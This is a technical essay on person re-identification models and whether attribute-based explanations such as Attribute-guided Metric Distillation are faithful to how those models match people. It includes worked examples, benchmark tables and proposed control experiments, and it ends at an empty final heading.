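# Are attribute-based explanations of person re-identification faithful to how the model matches people?

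## How does a re-identification model match people, and what is a faithful explanation?

Person re-identification (re-ID) is the task of finding images of the same person across cameras whose views do not overlap. An operator supplies one image, the query, and the system searches a stored set, the gallery, for other images of that person. Surveillance is the main use, though *Person Re-ID in 2025* (Balasubramanian, 2026) also lists smart cities and retail analytics. The images show whole bodies, often small, badly lit or half hidden, so matching has to rely largely on clothing and build rather than the face.

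An investigator may pursue someone because of a match, and a number alone is a poor reason to do so. Researchers have therefore built methods that explain matches in everyday words, such as "both wear a red jacket". In this field, an attribute is a property that a person can name, such as jacket colour, a backpack, hair length or gender. An attribute explanation is a claim about the model's computation, namely that certain attributes account for a match.

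### From a cropped image to a ranked gallery

*Deep Learning for Person Re-identification* (Ye, Shen and colleagues, 2020) divides building a re-ID system into five steps: collecting video, cutting out a box around each person, labelling which boxes show the same person, training the model, and retrieval. Only retrieval, which is a short step, involves the operator's query.

The system first resizes the crop, to 256 by 128 pixels in the standard recipe from Luo, Gu and colleagues (2019), *Bag of Tricks and A Strong Baseline for Deep Person Re-identification*. It then feeds the crop into a backbone, a large neural network that has already learned general visual features from ordinary photographs. Luo and colleagues used ResNet-50, a convolutional network that turns the crop into a coarse grid of 8 by 4 cells (16 by 8 in their improved version), with a long list of numbers at each cell. Pooling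 merges the lists into one, often by averaging. This single list is the embedding, the vector that represents the image from then on. It has 2,048 numbers in the ResNet-50 baseline of Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2017), *Improving Person Re-identification by Attribute and Identity Learning*.

Averaging discards information about where in the image a feature responded. If a feature responds strongly to the jacket in one image and equally strongly to the wall behind the person in another, the same number in the embedding rises by the same amount, and no later step can distinguish the two cases.

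Recent models pool more selectively. *FM-ReID* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts from a vision transformer, which divides the crop into small patches. It joins a summary of the whole image to five other vectors, each pooled from patches that the network has learned to select because they help tell people apart. The resulting embedding has 4,608 numbers. None of the five vectors has a name or an assigned body part.

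The system then computes a match score from two embeddings, q for the query and g for a gallery image. Two common choices are the Euclidean distance, whose square is the sum of (qₖ − gₖ)² over all coordinates k, and the cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between the vectors. *In Defense of the Triplet Loss for Person Re-Identification* (Hermans, Beyer and Leibe, 2017) points out that when the embeddings have length one, the squared distance equals 2 − 2 × cosine, so both scores rank the gallery in the same order. The system sorts the gallery by the chosen score and shows the top of the list.

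The model outputs only a distance. In *Explainable Person Re-Identification with Attribute-guided Metric Distillation*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) observe that a distance alone does not show the user why one gallery image is nearer than another. Their method tries to split the distance into a share for each attribute. The word "jacket" appears nowhere in the matching pipeline, so if it appears in an explanation, a separate procedure has usually added it after training. An explanation produced this way is called post-hoc.

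How much a shared attribute contributes to a match depends on which score is used. Suppose one coordinate tracked redness and equalled 0.6 in both unit-length embeddings. It would contribute (0.6 − 0.6)² = 0 to the squared distance but a large 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 to the cosine similarity, even though both scores rank the gallery identically. So "the red jackets account for the match" has no fixed meaning until one adds a comparison. The natural comparison is with the score the pair would have had if one of the jackets had been another colour.

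### What training rewards

Two training objectives, or losses, dominate the field. The identity loss treats each person in the training set as a class. A classifier holds one weight vector per person, takes the dot product of each vector with the embedding, and turns the results into probabilities. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability assigned to the correct person. Developers discard the classifier after training because the test set contains different people.

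The triplet loss works directly on distances. It takes an anchor image, a positive (the same person) and a negative (someone else), and equals max(0, m + d(anchor, positive) − d(anchor, negative)). The loss is zero when the positive is closer to the anchor than the negative is by at least the margin m, which Luo and colleagues set to 0.3. Hermans and colleagues made the loss effective by choosing hard cases. Each training batch contains several people, with a few images of each, and for every image the loss uses the least similar image of the same person and the most similar image of anyone else. Most supervised models still combine these two losses, including the September 2026 model of Li and colleagues.

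The only fact about a person in either formula is an identity number. Any cue that separates the training identities lowers the loss, even if it has no name in English or isn't part of the person. If someone in the training data appears mostly in front of one shop window, the window is a good cue. Hermans and colleagues remark that a model learns nothing from being shown repeatedly that people in differently coloured clothes are different people, but learns a great deal from look-alikes. Training on these hard examples pushes the model somewhat towards cues besides colour when colours match, but doesn't penalise it for using colour when they differ.

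An embedding can also move at right angles to a person's weight vector without changing that person's classification score. Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Intra-Class Diversity Loss for Person Re-Identification*, deliberately spread the images of one person out in those directions, aiming for better results on unseen people. In a plain classifier with 751 weight vectors (the number of training identities in one common benchmark) and 2,048 coordinates, at least 1,297 directions have no effect on the identity loss, although the triplet loss does depend on them. This matters for explanations because the match score counts every direction, including those in which training favored no particular values.

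### Benchmarks, accuracy and attribute labels

Researchers report two measures of accuracy. Rank-1 is the share of queries whose top result is correct. Mean average precision, or mAP, reflects the whole ranking. Each query's average precision is the mean of the precision values at the positions of its correct images, and mAP is the mean of these averages over all queries. For example, if the gallery holds two correct images and the model ranks them first and fourth, the query counts as a success under Rank-1 and its average precision is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75. If the model ranks them second and third, the query counts as a failure under Rank-1 and its average precision is about 0.58.

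Three benchmarks appear repeatedly in the literature. Market-1501 comes from cameras on the Tsinghua University campus, DukeMTMC-reID from cameras at Duke University, and MSMT17 from a larger set of indoor and outdoor cameras recording at different times and in different weather. The accuracy figures in the table come from Li and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Images | People | Cameras | Attributes labelled | Rank-1 (%) | mAP (%) |
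|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-1501 | 32,668 | 1,501 | 6 | 27 | 96.1 | 92.3 |
| DukeMTMC-reID | 36,411 | 1,404, plus 408 distractors | 8 | 23 | 92.2 | 85.0 |
| MSMT17 | 126,441 | 4,101 | 15 | none in the Lin set | 91.3 | 79.8 |

Ye and colleagues cite a human Rank-1 accuracy of 93.5% on Market-1501, which most of the methods they reviewed in 2020 had already passed. But Rank-1 accuracy counts a correct top result the same whatever cue produced it, so a model can score well on one benchmark by using cues that work only there. The full recipe of Luo and colleagues reached 86.4% Rank-1 on DukeMTMC-reID after training on that dataset, but only 27.5% after training on Market-1501. Dropping one of their training tricks, which blanks out random rectangles in the training images, raised the second figure to 41.4%. Some of what the model learned from Market-1501 did not transfer, but we can't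 tell what from these figures alone.

The attribute labels come from Lin and colleagues, who annotated Market-1501 and DukeMTMC-reID by hand. The Market-1501 labels cover gender, age, hair length, sleeve length, length and type of lower-body clothing, hat, three kinds of bag, eight upper-body colours and nine lower-body colours. The DukeMTMC-reID list is similar, but adds shoes and omits hair and age. Neither list contains "red jacket". The closest description combines red upper-body clothing with long sleeves in Market-1501, or with a long upper garment in DukeMTMC-reID.

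Lin and colleagues assigned these labels per identity, not per image. In their example, a person's backpack is clearly visible in one picture and barely visible in another, but both pictures are labelled "backpack". If someone took off a jacket between two cameras, the pictures from both would still have the same jacket label.

The dataset gives every image of the same person identical labels on every attribute. For any correct match, an explanation that draws on these labels can therefore list all 27 attributes as shared and be right about each one according to the dataset, even if the model used only the background. Agreement between an explanation and the labels is thus no evidence about how the model matched the images, and it may not even be evidence about what the two images show.

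### Faithful and plausible, encoded and used

The vocabulary for this problem comes mostly from research on language. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that their field kept conflating plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, with faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the model's output. One of their examples is a text generator that learns from explanations written by people and then supplies reasons for another model's decisions. Its training rewards sentences that resemble human reasons, so it produces plausible explanations, but nothing guarantees that they relate to the decisions. In another example, a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing reason, and assumes the prediction was based on that reason. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that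 a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there. A police officer who reads "both wear a red jacket" as the explanation for a re-identification match is in much the same position.

Jacovi and Goldberg's rules for evaluating faithfulness apply directly to re-ID. People should not rate faithfulness, because anyone who could see whether an explanation fits the model would not need the explanation. Labels written by people, including attribute labels, should not be the standard either, because they record what the model should have noticed rather than what it used. Explanations can also help users do better without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when it highlights content words, and would make better decisions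 even though the explanations are made up.

The same gap exists for images. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026), a study of breast scans, points out that a heat map can highlight a lesion even though changing that region hardly affects the model's prediction. Conversely, a faithful map may look useless to a clinician because the model relies on something irrelevant to the disease.

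Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation shorter than the computation must leave something out, and Jacovi and Goldberg think we will probably never find a strictly faithful one. They prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model and task, or for a given range of inputs. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure this, and the November 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* still describes it as an open problem.

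A second pair of terms, "encoded" and "used", describes how an attribute relates to the embedding and the match score. An attribute is encoded if one can read it from the embedding, typically by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict "red jacket" from the vector. It is used if changing it, in the image or in the embedding, changes the match score. *Amnesic Probing* (2020), a study of language models, argues for separating the two because a probe's ability to extract information is not evidence for or against the model relying on it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this problem to the probe being a separate model with its own training, and reports experiments in which removing a property that probes could read easily did not necessarily reduce the model's performance much.

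A re-ID match score is computed directly from the final embedding and sums over every coordinate, so no later layer can discard what the embedding encodes, as can happen in a language model. An attribute that shifts the embedding will therefore nearly always shift the score a little. But a probe can detect a tiny, consistent difference, and can reach high accuracy on an attribute that moves the score by only a thousandth. So for re-ID it is usually more useful to measure how much the model uses an attribute than to test whether it uses it at all.

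### The red jacket

A query image comes from a camera in one corridor of an office building, and a gallery image comes from a camera in another. Both show a person with a broad build in a red jacket, and the two corridors have the same pale walls and warm lamps. The model ranks the gallery image first, and the attached explanation reads "both wear a red jacket".

At least three mechanisms would give this result. The model may respond to jacket colour, which is a reasonable guess because *What really matters for person re-identification?* (December 2025) found that clothing colour had the largest effects on accuracy in both Market-1501 and DukeMTMC-reID. It may respond to the background and the tint of the light, which is also plausible because Song, Park and Lee (2025), in *Exploring the Camera Bias of Person Re-identification*, found that images from the same camera tend to lie closer together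 in the embedding. Or it may respond to body shape. Of the four attributes that *AttriBE* (2026) compared, body mass index was the most strongly encoded in the final embedding, though this does not show that the model uses it to match people.

A toy example shows why the match itself cannot reveal which attribute a model relies on most. Let the squared distance between two images be a weighted sum of three terms, for colour, scene and build, each 0 if the images agree and 1 if they differ. One model gives colour a weight of 0.90 and the other two terms 0.05 each. A second model gives the 0.90 to scene, and a third gives it to build. The office pair agrees on all three attributes, so its distance is zero whatever the weights. The models give different distances only when someone changes one of the images.

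| Squared distance | Original pair | One jacket recoloured blue | One background and tint replaced | One person's build altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour model | 0 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Scene model | 0 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Build model | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

"Both wear a red jacket" is true of the pictures in every row, but it is a faithful explanation of the match only in the first. In the second row, the model would have placed the pair close together whatever colour the jackets were. If the query had shown a stranger in that corridor with the same build and a blue coat, the model would have matched the stranger almost as well.

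An operator who doubts the explanation will look at the two images again, see two red jackets, and feel reassured. This check confirms that the explanation describes the images correctly, but not that the model used the jackets to match them. Jacovi and Goldberg note that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason alike. That assumption is plainly false for a single pair of images, as the first column of the table shows, but it becomes more reasonable as the range of inputs widens. This is the argument for interventions, which deliberately change one factor to see whether the score changes.

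Real models will not fit so neatly into one row. With weights of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, the jacket matters most but accounts for less than half of what could have separated the pair. Whether the sentence is then faithful enough depends on how the reader wants to use it.

### A score, a ranking or a decision

Whether an explanation is faithful also depends on which of the model's outputs it is meant to explain. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that anyone testing faithfulness has to specify what they are comparing and justify the choice. Research on search engines already has categories for this. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) distinguishes pointwise explanations (why an item received its score), pairwise explanations (why one item ranks above another) and listwise explanations (why the top of the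 list looks as it does).

An explanation of the scores may not explain the ranking, even in the colour model, where the jacket explanation looked safest. Suppose the second image in the ranking shows a different broad-built person, also in a red jacket, in a corridor with green walls. Its squared distance from the query is 0.05, against 0 for the first. The jacket explains why both distances are so low, but not why the first image ranks above the second, because the jacket's colour terms are equal and the whole difference comes from the wall. The jacket does explain why the first image ranks above a third, which shows a blue coat in the original corridor at a distance of 0.90. In a gallery full of staff in red uniforms, "both wear a red jacket" could faithfully explain every score without explaining the order.

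*Faithfully Explaining Rankings in a News Recommender System* (2018) gives the opposite case, in which an explanation of an item's score misses what matters for the ranking. A feature has a weight of 0.3 and a value of 0 for the item, so it adds 0.3 × 0 = 0 to the score, and a pointwise explanation leaves it out. A listwise explanation would mark it as the most important feature.

The usual benchmarks never require a yes/no decision, because the query person is always somewhere in the gallery and the model only has to sort the images. Ye and colleagues point out that in practice the person may be absent, or the user may want to know whether two given images show the same person. Someone then has to set a threshold. With a threshold of 0.10, the colour model accepts both people in red, and the jacket is a fair explanation of each "yes", because recolouring it flips the answer while changing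 the background does not. With a threshold of 0.03, the model accepts only the first image. Changing the wall or the person's build would now overturn that "yes", as changing the jacket would, so naming only the jacket is misleading, even though the model, the images and the score haven't changed.

The training losses are little help in choosing the threshold. Luo and colleagues illustrate this for the triplet loss with two cases, one where the same person is at a distance of 0.3 and a stranger at 0.5, and another where the distances are 1.3 and 1.5. With a margin of 0.3, the loss is 0.1 in both cases because it depends only on the difference between the two distances. A correct match in one part of the embedding space can therefore have a distance of 1.3, while a stranger in another part has a distance of 0.5. Whoever runs the system chooses the threshold, and a "yes" depends on that choice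 as much as on anything the two people are wearing.

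## Can the distance between two people be divided among attributes?

The most direct way to explain a distance in words would be to divide it among attributes, such as the jacket and the backpack. Chen and colleagues do this with Attribute-guided Metric Distillation (AMD). For any pair of images, AMD produces a list of attributes with percentages that add up to 100, and a heat map for each attribute.

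AMD's percentages divide up the difference between two images. A large share for "red upper clothing" means that the images differ a lot on that attribute, so AMD never produces an explanation such as "both wear a red jacket", and its lists are easy to misread. The *Supplementary Material* by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) includes an example with two images of one person in a red top. Red upper clothing is first on the list, with 11.08% of a distance of 32.6. An operator could think the red top brought the images closer together, when it added more to the distance between them than any other attribute.

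### Inside the interpreter

AMD uses two networks. The target is the re-ID model being explained, and its weights stay frozen. The interpreter is a second network with the same architecture. It reuses the first three of the target's five stages, because early layers respond to the colours and textures that attributes depend on. Its later stages start from weights learned on ordinary photographs and continue training. Two small final convolutional layers produce one attention map per attribute. Each map is a grid of positive weights, one for each cell of the target's final feature grid. There are 26 maps for Market-1501 (the labels of Lin and colleagues, excluding age) and 23 for DukeMTMC-reID.

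For a pair of images from Market-1501, the calculation runs as follows.

1. The target turns each image into its final grid of features.
2. The interpreter produces 26 attention maps for each image.
3. For attribute k, the method multiplies each image's feature grid by that image's map k, cell by cell, and pools the result into a vector.
4. The Euclidean distance between the two vectors is the attribute distance dₖ.
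5. The share of attribute k is dₖ divided by the sum of all 26 attribute distances.

A map scales every feature in a cell by the same factor, so the map for "red upper clothing" can pick out the torso but can't separate the colour of a jacket from its cut, a logo or a shadow across it. Eight upper-body colours and sleeve length all belong to roughly the same patch of the image, and only training, not the calculation itself, can make one of those nine maps correspond to red.

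The explanation also depends on the function that produces the weights. For an input x, it returns κ(x + 1)^τ above zero and κeˣ below, with τ = 0.5 and κ = 1/M, where M is the number of attributes. Chen and colleagues chose it partly to stop large items such as coats and trousers from dominating hats and shoes. They regard that dominance as a bias in the explanation, but the target model may really get most of its distance from coats and trousers. In that case, an interpreter that evens out the contributions hides how much the model relies on those items.

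Three loss terms train the interpreter. The first is a distillation loss, which trains the interpreter to reproduce the target's output. It is |d − Σdₖ|, the gap between the target's distance d and the sum of the attribute distances. The other two, called attribute prior losses, compare the labels of the two people and push the interpreter to give larger shares to the attributes on which the labels differ. The total is the distillation loss plus 10 times one prior loss and 50 times the other. No term measures how the target's distance changes when an image is changed.

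### What the scores measure

The table shows results for targets with a ResNet-50 backbone. In the last two rows, both the target and the interpreter were trained on one dataset and tested on the other.

| Trained on → tested on | Rank-1, target / interpreter (%) | mAP, target / interpreter (%) | X-mAP, differing (%) | X-mAP, shared (%) | Reconstruction error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market → Market | 94.77 / 94.74 | 87.15 / 87.11 | 74.29 | 96.59 | 1.99 |
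| Duke → Duke | 88.24 / 87.84 | 75.54 / 75.27 | 70.30 | 96.03 | 1.73 |
| Market → Duke | 45.02 / 47.08 | 26.43 / 28.41 | 59.01 | 91.47 | 2.16 |
| Duke → Market | 53.15 / 54.48 | 24.48 / 25.48 | 59.19 | 92.17 | 1.56 |

Reconstruction error is the average of |d − Σdₖ| / d over all pairs of a query and a gallery image. It measures how closely the attribute distances dₖ add up to the total distance d. The interpreter's Rank-1 and mAP come from ranking the gallery by Σdₖ instead of d, so they also test the sum, in this case whether its small errors make the ranking worse.

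X-mAP tests each attribute's share of the distance, but against the attribute labels. For each pair of different people, it ranks the 26 attributes by share, largest first, and computes the average precision of those whose labels differ. The version for shared attributes ranks them smallest first. The score of 74.29% for differing attributes is well above chance, because a random order scores about 25% on average if four of the 26 labels differ. The 96.59% for shared attributes is closer to chance, because a random order scores about 86% if the other 22 are shared.

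Chen and colleagues conclude that little information is lost in the decomposition and that the X-mAP figures reflect the "rationality and correctness" of the interpreter. The total distances are accurate, but that doesn't necessarily mean the shares assigned to individual attributes are.

### One total, many splits

Suppose a pair is at distance 1.00 and there are only two attributes, jacket and bag. One interpreter assigns 0.6 to the jacket and 0.4 to the bag. Another assigns 0.1 to the jacket and 0.9 to the bag. Both sums are exactly 1.00, so both interpreters have zero distillation loss and zero reconstruction error, even though the first attributes more of the distance to the jacket and the second attributes more to the bag.

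Even thousands of pairs don't determine how to divide the distance, although the interpreter has to use the same maps for an image in every pair. Suppose it gives every image the same maps, with a weight of 0.6 in every cell of the jacket map and 0.4 in every cell of the bag map. Scaling a feature grid by 0.6 scales the pooled vector by 0.6, so the jacket distance is 0.6d and the bag distance is 0.4d for every pair in the dataset. These distances always add up to the correct total, but so would those from weights of 0.1 and 0.9.

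AMD's design allows a solution of this kind. When the last layer outputs zero everywhere, the weighting function returns 1/26 in every cell of every map. Each attribute then gets 3.8% of every distance, and the reconstruction is perfect. (This assumes that the system doesn't rescale embeddings to length one. The distances in Chen and colleagues' supplement support that assumption, since they run from 24.5 to 40.2 and two vectors of length one can be at most 2 apart.) A reconstruction error of 1.99% is therefore slightly worse than an interpreter could achieve without using the images.

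The names are just as loose. Swap the map called "backpack" with the map called "hat" in every image, and no total changes.

Chen and colleagues knew that the total distance doesn't determine each attribute's share. They write that with the distillation loss alone, the interpreter "cannot decompose the distance in a human understandable way", because it tends to assign the whole distance to a few dominant attributes. They added the attribute prior to correct this. But their objection is about whether people can understand the result. The section above on faithful and plausible explanations gives a reason to be wary of that objection, since the target model may use a few dominant attributes.

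A more basic difficulty, which would remain even if someone knew exactly what the target computed, is that distances don't naturally add. Suppose the jackets move the two embeddings apart by 0.6 in one direction and the bags move them apart by 0.8 at right angles to it. The distance is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1.00. Making only the jackets identical reduces it to 0.8, a drop of 0.2, and making only the bags identical reduces it to 0.6, a drop of 0.4. The two drops sum to 0.6, not 1.00. If both differences are removed in turn, the jacket accounts for 0.2 when it goes first and 0.6 when it goes second. Averaging over the two orders, which gives the Shapley value, assigns 0.4 to the jacket and 0.6 to the bag. Splitting the squared distance assigns them 0.36 and 0.64. Each of these is a defensible measure of how much of the distance is due to the jacket, so anyone who reports a percentage has to say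 which rule produced it. AMD's percentages correspond to none of these rules.

### The prior, worked through

The distillation loss does not determine each attribute's share of the distance, so the prior losses do. Chen and colleagues base these losses on the observation that differences between two people come mainly from attributes that only one of them has.

Let M be the number of attributes and E the number whose labels differ between two people. Each colour has its own yes/no label, so a red top and a blue top differ in two labels. Two people who differ only in the colours of their tops and trousers have E = 4, with M = 26.

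The first prior loss sets a minimum for the differing attributes' combined share of the distance. This share should be at least r = (E/M)^υ, where E is the number of differing attributes, M is the total number of attributes, and υ is 0.5 in the experiments. Here r = √(4/26) ≈ 0.392, so the four differing attributes should account for at least 39% of the distance, though they make up only 15% of the list. The 22 shared attributes should account for at most 61%.

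The second prior loss bounds each attribute separately:

- each differing attribute should have at least e^(−λ) × r/E, which is e^(−λ) × 0.0981;
- each shared attribute should have at most e^λ × (1 − r)/(M − E), which is e^λ × 0.0276.

Chen and colleagues choose λ so that the two bounds are equal. This requires e^(2λ) = 0.0981/0.0276 ≈ 3.55, so λ ≈ 0.63, and both bounds are about 0.052. Each differing attribute should have at least 5.2% of the distance, and each shared attribute at most 5.2%. If the two people differed in one attribute instead of four, the minimum for that attribute would be 19.6% from the first loss, and the maximum for each of the others would be 7.9%.

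In general, λ = ½ ln[(M − E)r / (E(1 − r))]. *AttriMeter* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021), another account of the same method, gives an equivalent formula. *Aerial-Ground Person Re-ID* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reprints the formula without the necessary brackets around M − E. With the numbers above, this would make the minimum for a differing attribute 3.1% and the ceiling for a shared one 8.8%. A shared attribute could then outrank a differing one without penalty from the individual bounds, which is what the bounds are meant to prevent.

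When the bounds are equal, an interpreter that satisfies them on a given pair ranks every differing attribute above every shared one, apart from ties. X-mAP is highest for this ordering, so zero prior loss means an X-mAP of 100%, whatever the target used to compute the distance. Because many splits fit the same total, the interpreter can satisfy the prior without increasing its reconstruction error.

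The scene model from the office corridor gets nearly all its distance from walls and lighting. When it compares two people in different corridors whose tops and trousers differ in colour, the prior still assigns 39% of the distance to the four colours. AMD divides the whole distance among the listed attributes by construction, and the wall isn't listed, so the other 61% has to go to attributes that the two people share, such as hair length and the absence of a hat. *AttriMeter* suggests that the interpreter's small loss of accuracy may come from features the attributes can't explain, which would leave only a small part of the distance unexplained, but even constant maps "explain" all of it.

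On test images, the interpreter has no labels and must work out from the pictures which attributes differ. An X-mAP of 74.29% shows that it has learned to do this fairly well for people it has never seen, from labels that record who owns a backpack but not where the backpack is. This is an achievement in attribute recognition, but X-mAP does not measure how the model's output changes when one keeps or removes the parts of the input that the explanation singles out. Two of the three measures of faithfulness in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, depend on that change.

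Chen and colleagues considered deletion tests, which blank out image regions and record the change in the output, but set them aside on the grounds that they were designed mainly for classification. This is not a strong reason, because a distance is a number, like a class score, and one can blank out a backpack and recompute the distance.

Explanations of true matches are tested even less, because two images of the same person never have labelled differences. A training batch of six people with four images each yields 576 pairs, of which 96 join two images of the same person or an image to itself. For these pairs, the first prior loss is satisfied automatically and the formula for the second divides by zero. The ceiling on shared attributes rises without limit as E approaches zero, so the natural reading is that the prior does not constrain these pairs. X-mAP also leaves them out. An investigator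 would act on these matches, yet the only published measure of their explanations is whether the attributes' shares add up to the correct total.

### Equal scores, different explanations

If the argument so far is right, very different explanations of one model could score alike. An experiment by Chen and colleagues supports this, although they ran it for another purpose. They trained five interpreters for the same ResNet-50 target on Market-1501, sharing from one to all five of the target's stages. X-mAP for differing attributes ranged only from 73.79% to 74.47%, and mAP from 86.27% to 87.11%.

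The attention maps differed, though. With one shared stage they were scattered over small details, and with five they concentrated on the centres of objects. Chen and colleagues chose three to balance low-level patterns and high-level concepts, and they acknowledge that they could not have based this choice on the scores. The maps therefore give several answers about where in the image the difference measured by this target model lies, and no measurement favours one of them.

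They also infer from the equal scores that every stage of the target may have learned to distinguish attributes. That is reasonable, at least for the interpreter that shares all five stages, where only the small head on top is trained. But it shows only that the target's features encode attributes, not that the target uses them in proportion to the shares.

In *AttriMeter*, Chen and colleagues varied the target model instead. They stopped its training early to get weaker versions and trained an interpreter for each one on Market-1501.

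| Target | Epochs of training | mAP, target (%) | mAP, interpreter (%) | X-mAP, differing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeSt-50 | 12 | 48.33 | 54.52 | 70.99 |
| ResNeSt-50 | 15 | 68.47 | 70.90 | 71.14 |
| ResNeSt-50 | 60 | 88.72 | 86.87 | 74.31 |
| ResNet-50 | 15 | 58.28 | 61.60 | 73.96 |
| ResNet-50 | 21 | 70.22 | 71.79 | 73.70 |
| ResNet-50 | 60 | 87.09 | 86.23 | 74.97 |

They take the steady X-mAP as a sign that the method works with models of different ability. It could also mean that X-mAP mostly measures something other than the model, presumably how well the interpreter recognises attributes, because the target's mAP nearly doubles from the first row to the third while X-mAP rises by only about three points. Researchers who work on saliency maps use a stricter version of this comparison, in which they randomise the model's weights and check whether the map changes.

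One observation in *AttriMeter* counts in the method's favour. In the example pairs, the shares of the differing attributes were clearly smaller for the ResNeSt-50 target trained for 12 epochs than for the one trained for 60, and smaller for ResNet-50 than for ResNeSt-50. The prior is the same in each case, so the target must have some influence on the shares. But this is a visual comparison of a few pairs, and it concerns the overall size of the shares, not whether AMD gives the larger share to the right attribute.

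### An explanation that outperforms the model

When the target and the interpreter were trained on Market-1501 and tested on DukeMTMC-reID, ranking the gallery by the interpreter's totals gave a Rank-1 accuracy of 47.08%, compared with 45.02% for the target's distances. With the datasets swapped, the accuracies were 54.48% and 53.15%. Chen and colleagues suggest that attributes carry over to a new dataset better than the target's visual features do, which may well be true.

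Improving on the target's ranking is an odd result for an explanation, however. The totals differ from the target's distances by only 2.16% on average, but that is enough to reorder a gallery. A 2% error on a distance of 40 is 0.8, and many candidates' distances will differ by less than that. The errors improved the ranking, whereas random noise would tend to worsen it, so they carry information about identity that the target's score either lacked or underused. That information came from the attribute labels or from the interpreter's own layers. The effect is larger for the half-trained targets in the table above, with a gain of six points of mAP for the weakest.

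The cross-dataset runs also show that reconstruction error can miss mistakes in how the distance is divided among attributes. Reconstruction error hardly changed, while X-mAP for differing attributes fell from above 70% to about 59%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the interpreter gives incorrect explanations for attributes that occur in only one of the datasets. In one of their examples, an interpreter trained on Market-1501 compares two people from DukeMTMC-reID. Neither is wearing yellow, yet it attributes 15.56% of the distance to "yellow upper clothing", more than to any other attribute. For attributes that a person lacks, the maps usually spread over the whole figure, so the interpreter may be assigning to "yellow" whatever distance it did not assign to other attributes.

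The other examples in the supplement show that the distance can be spread fairly evenly across attributes. For two images of one person carrying a backpack, the backpack ranks first at 7.18%, followed by blue lower clothing at 6.47% and red upper clothing at 5.87%. An even split among 26 attributes would give each 3.8%. A reader who sees only "backpack" as the leading reason is missing about 93% of the distance.

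### Does re-weighting need labels at test time?

As a by-product, Chen and colleagues also use the attribute distances to re-rank the gallery. For each pair, they add the largest distance among the differing attributes to the target's original distance. This raised accuracy for all five models they tried on both datasets. The largest gain was 1.7 points of Rank-1, for Luo and colleagues' baseline on DukeMTMC-reID, and the smallest was 0.1 points of mAP.

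As written, the formula needs attribute labels for the query and every gallery image. It takes its maximum over the differing attributes, and Chen and colleagues define that set only by comparing the two people's labels. They give no version that works from predicted attributes. One could easily be built, for instance by taking the maximum over all 26 attributes, but they don't report doing this.

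The distinction matters because, with these labels, the distance of a true match doesn't change, while almost every stranger is penalized. Suppose the correct image is at a distance of 33 and a stranger with four labelled differences is at 32. If the shares obey the prior, the largest of the four is at least 9.8% of the distance, which adds about 3.1 and moves the stranger to 35.1. The correct image now ranks first because the labels partly reveal identity.

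*What really matters for person re-identification?* shows how much such labels can improve matching. Its model uses the true attribute labels at test time and reaches 95.5% mAP on Market-1501, compared with 89.6% for the baseline it builds on. The paper warns against comparing that figure directly with results from methods that work without labels. AMD's gains on the same benchmark are far smaller, at most 1.4 points of mAP, possibly because predicted attributes took the place of the labels or because most of the remaining errors involve people who look alike and have the same labels.

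On either reading, we can infer little about faithfulness from the gain. If adding attribute information from outside improves a score, the score did not already fully reflect that information. *In PRAISE of Attributes* (2026) uses the same idea without the explanatory claim. It adds a small attribute-agreement term to the identity score and describes the term as auxiliary evidence, because many people share a colour or an accessory.

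### The boots

The most interesting argument for AMD comes from its attention maps for footwear on DukeMTMC-reID, which Chen and colleagues averaged over all images with a given label. The map for shoe colour covered the feet, while the map for boots also covered the head. Boots are correlated with being female and with hair in this dataset, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the re-ID model has learned biased knowledge about boots and that the interpreter has revealed it.

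If that is right, AMD has found a reason nobody would have proposed, which is what we want from a faithful method. An interpreter that only imitated human explanations would have highlighted the feet.

But the interpreter could have learned the bias from its own training. It trained on pairs whose boot labels differed, and in many of those pairs one person was a woman and the other a man. The prior pushed it to give boots a large share of the distance on such pairs, and a boot map that includes the head helps it do that even if the target model doesn't represent boots at all. The finding is good evidence of a correlation in the dataset, but it doesn't establish whether that correlation also affects the target's distances.

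Training a second interpreter for the same frozen model could settle the question. In its training data, any pair with different boot labels would have the same gender. If the head disappeared from the map, the bias came from the first interpreter's training pairs.

### Missing controls

Neither account of AMD includes a case where the right answer is known in advance. Several experiments would provide one with existing technology.

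The simplest test is to shuffle the attribute labels among the training identities and train the interpreter again. The argument from constant maps predicts that reconstruction error would stay low, since the attribute contributions can add up to the right total whatever the labels are. X-mAP, measured on the real labels, should fall sharply. A more direct test reverses the prior, so that shared attributes must account for most of the distance. If the interpreter still reproduced the target model's distances to within about 2%, the ordering in the published explanations would come from the prior.

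X-mAP also needs a better baseline than a random order. Some attributes differ between people far more often than others, so ranking them by that frequency, in the same order for every pair, would beat chance without using the images or the model. How close this ranking would come to the 74.29% is unknown.

The most informative control is to test the method on a model trained to rely on a known cue. One could train a re-ID model on images in which everything except the trousers is grey, so that trouser colour is the only colour it can learn to use, and then show it pairs in ordinary colours that differ in both trousers and top. A faithful method should attribute almost none of the distance to the top's colour. AMD's prior guarantees a minimum share to every labelled difference, so there is reason to expect it to fail. A cue missing from the attribute list, such as a coloured square in the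 corner of the image, would be a harder test, because AMD has no way to report that none of the listed attributes explains the distance.

### Later use and criticism

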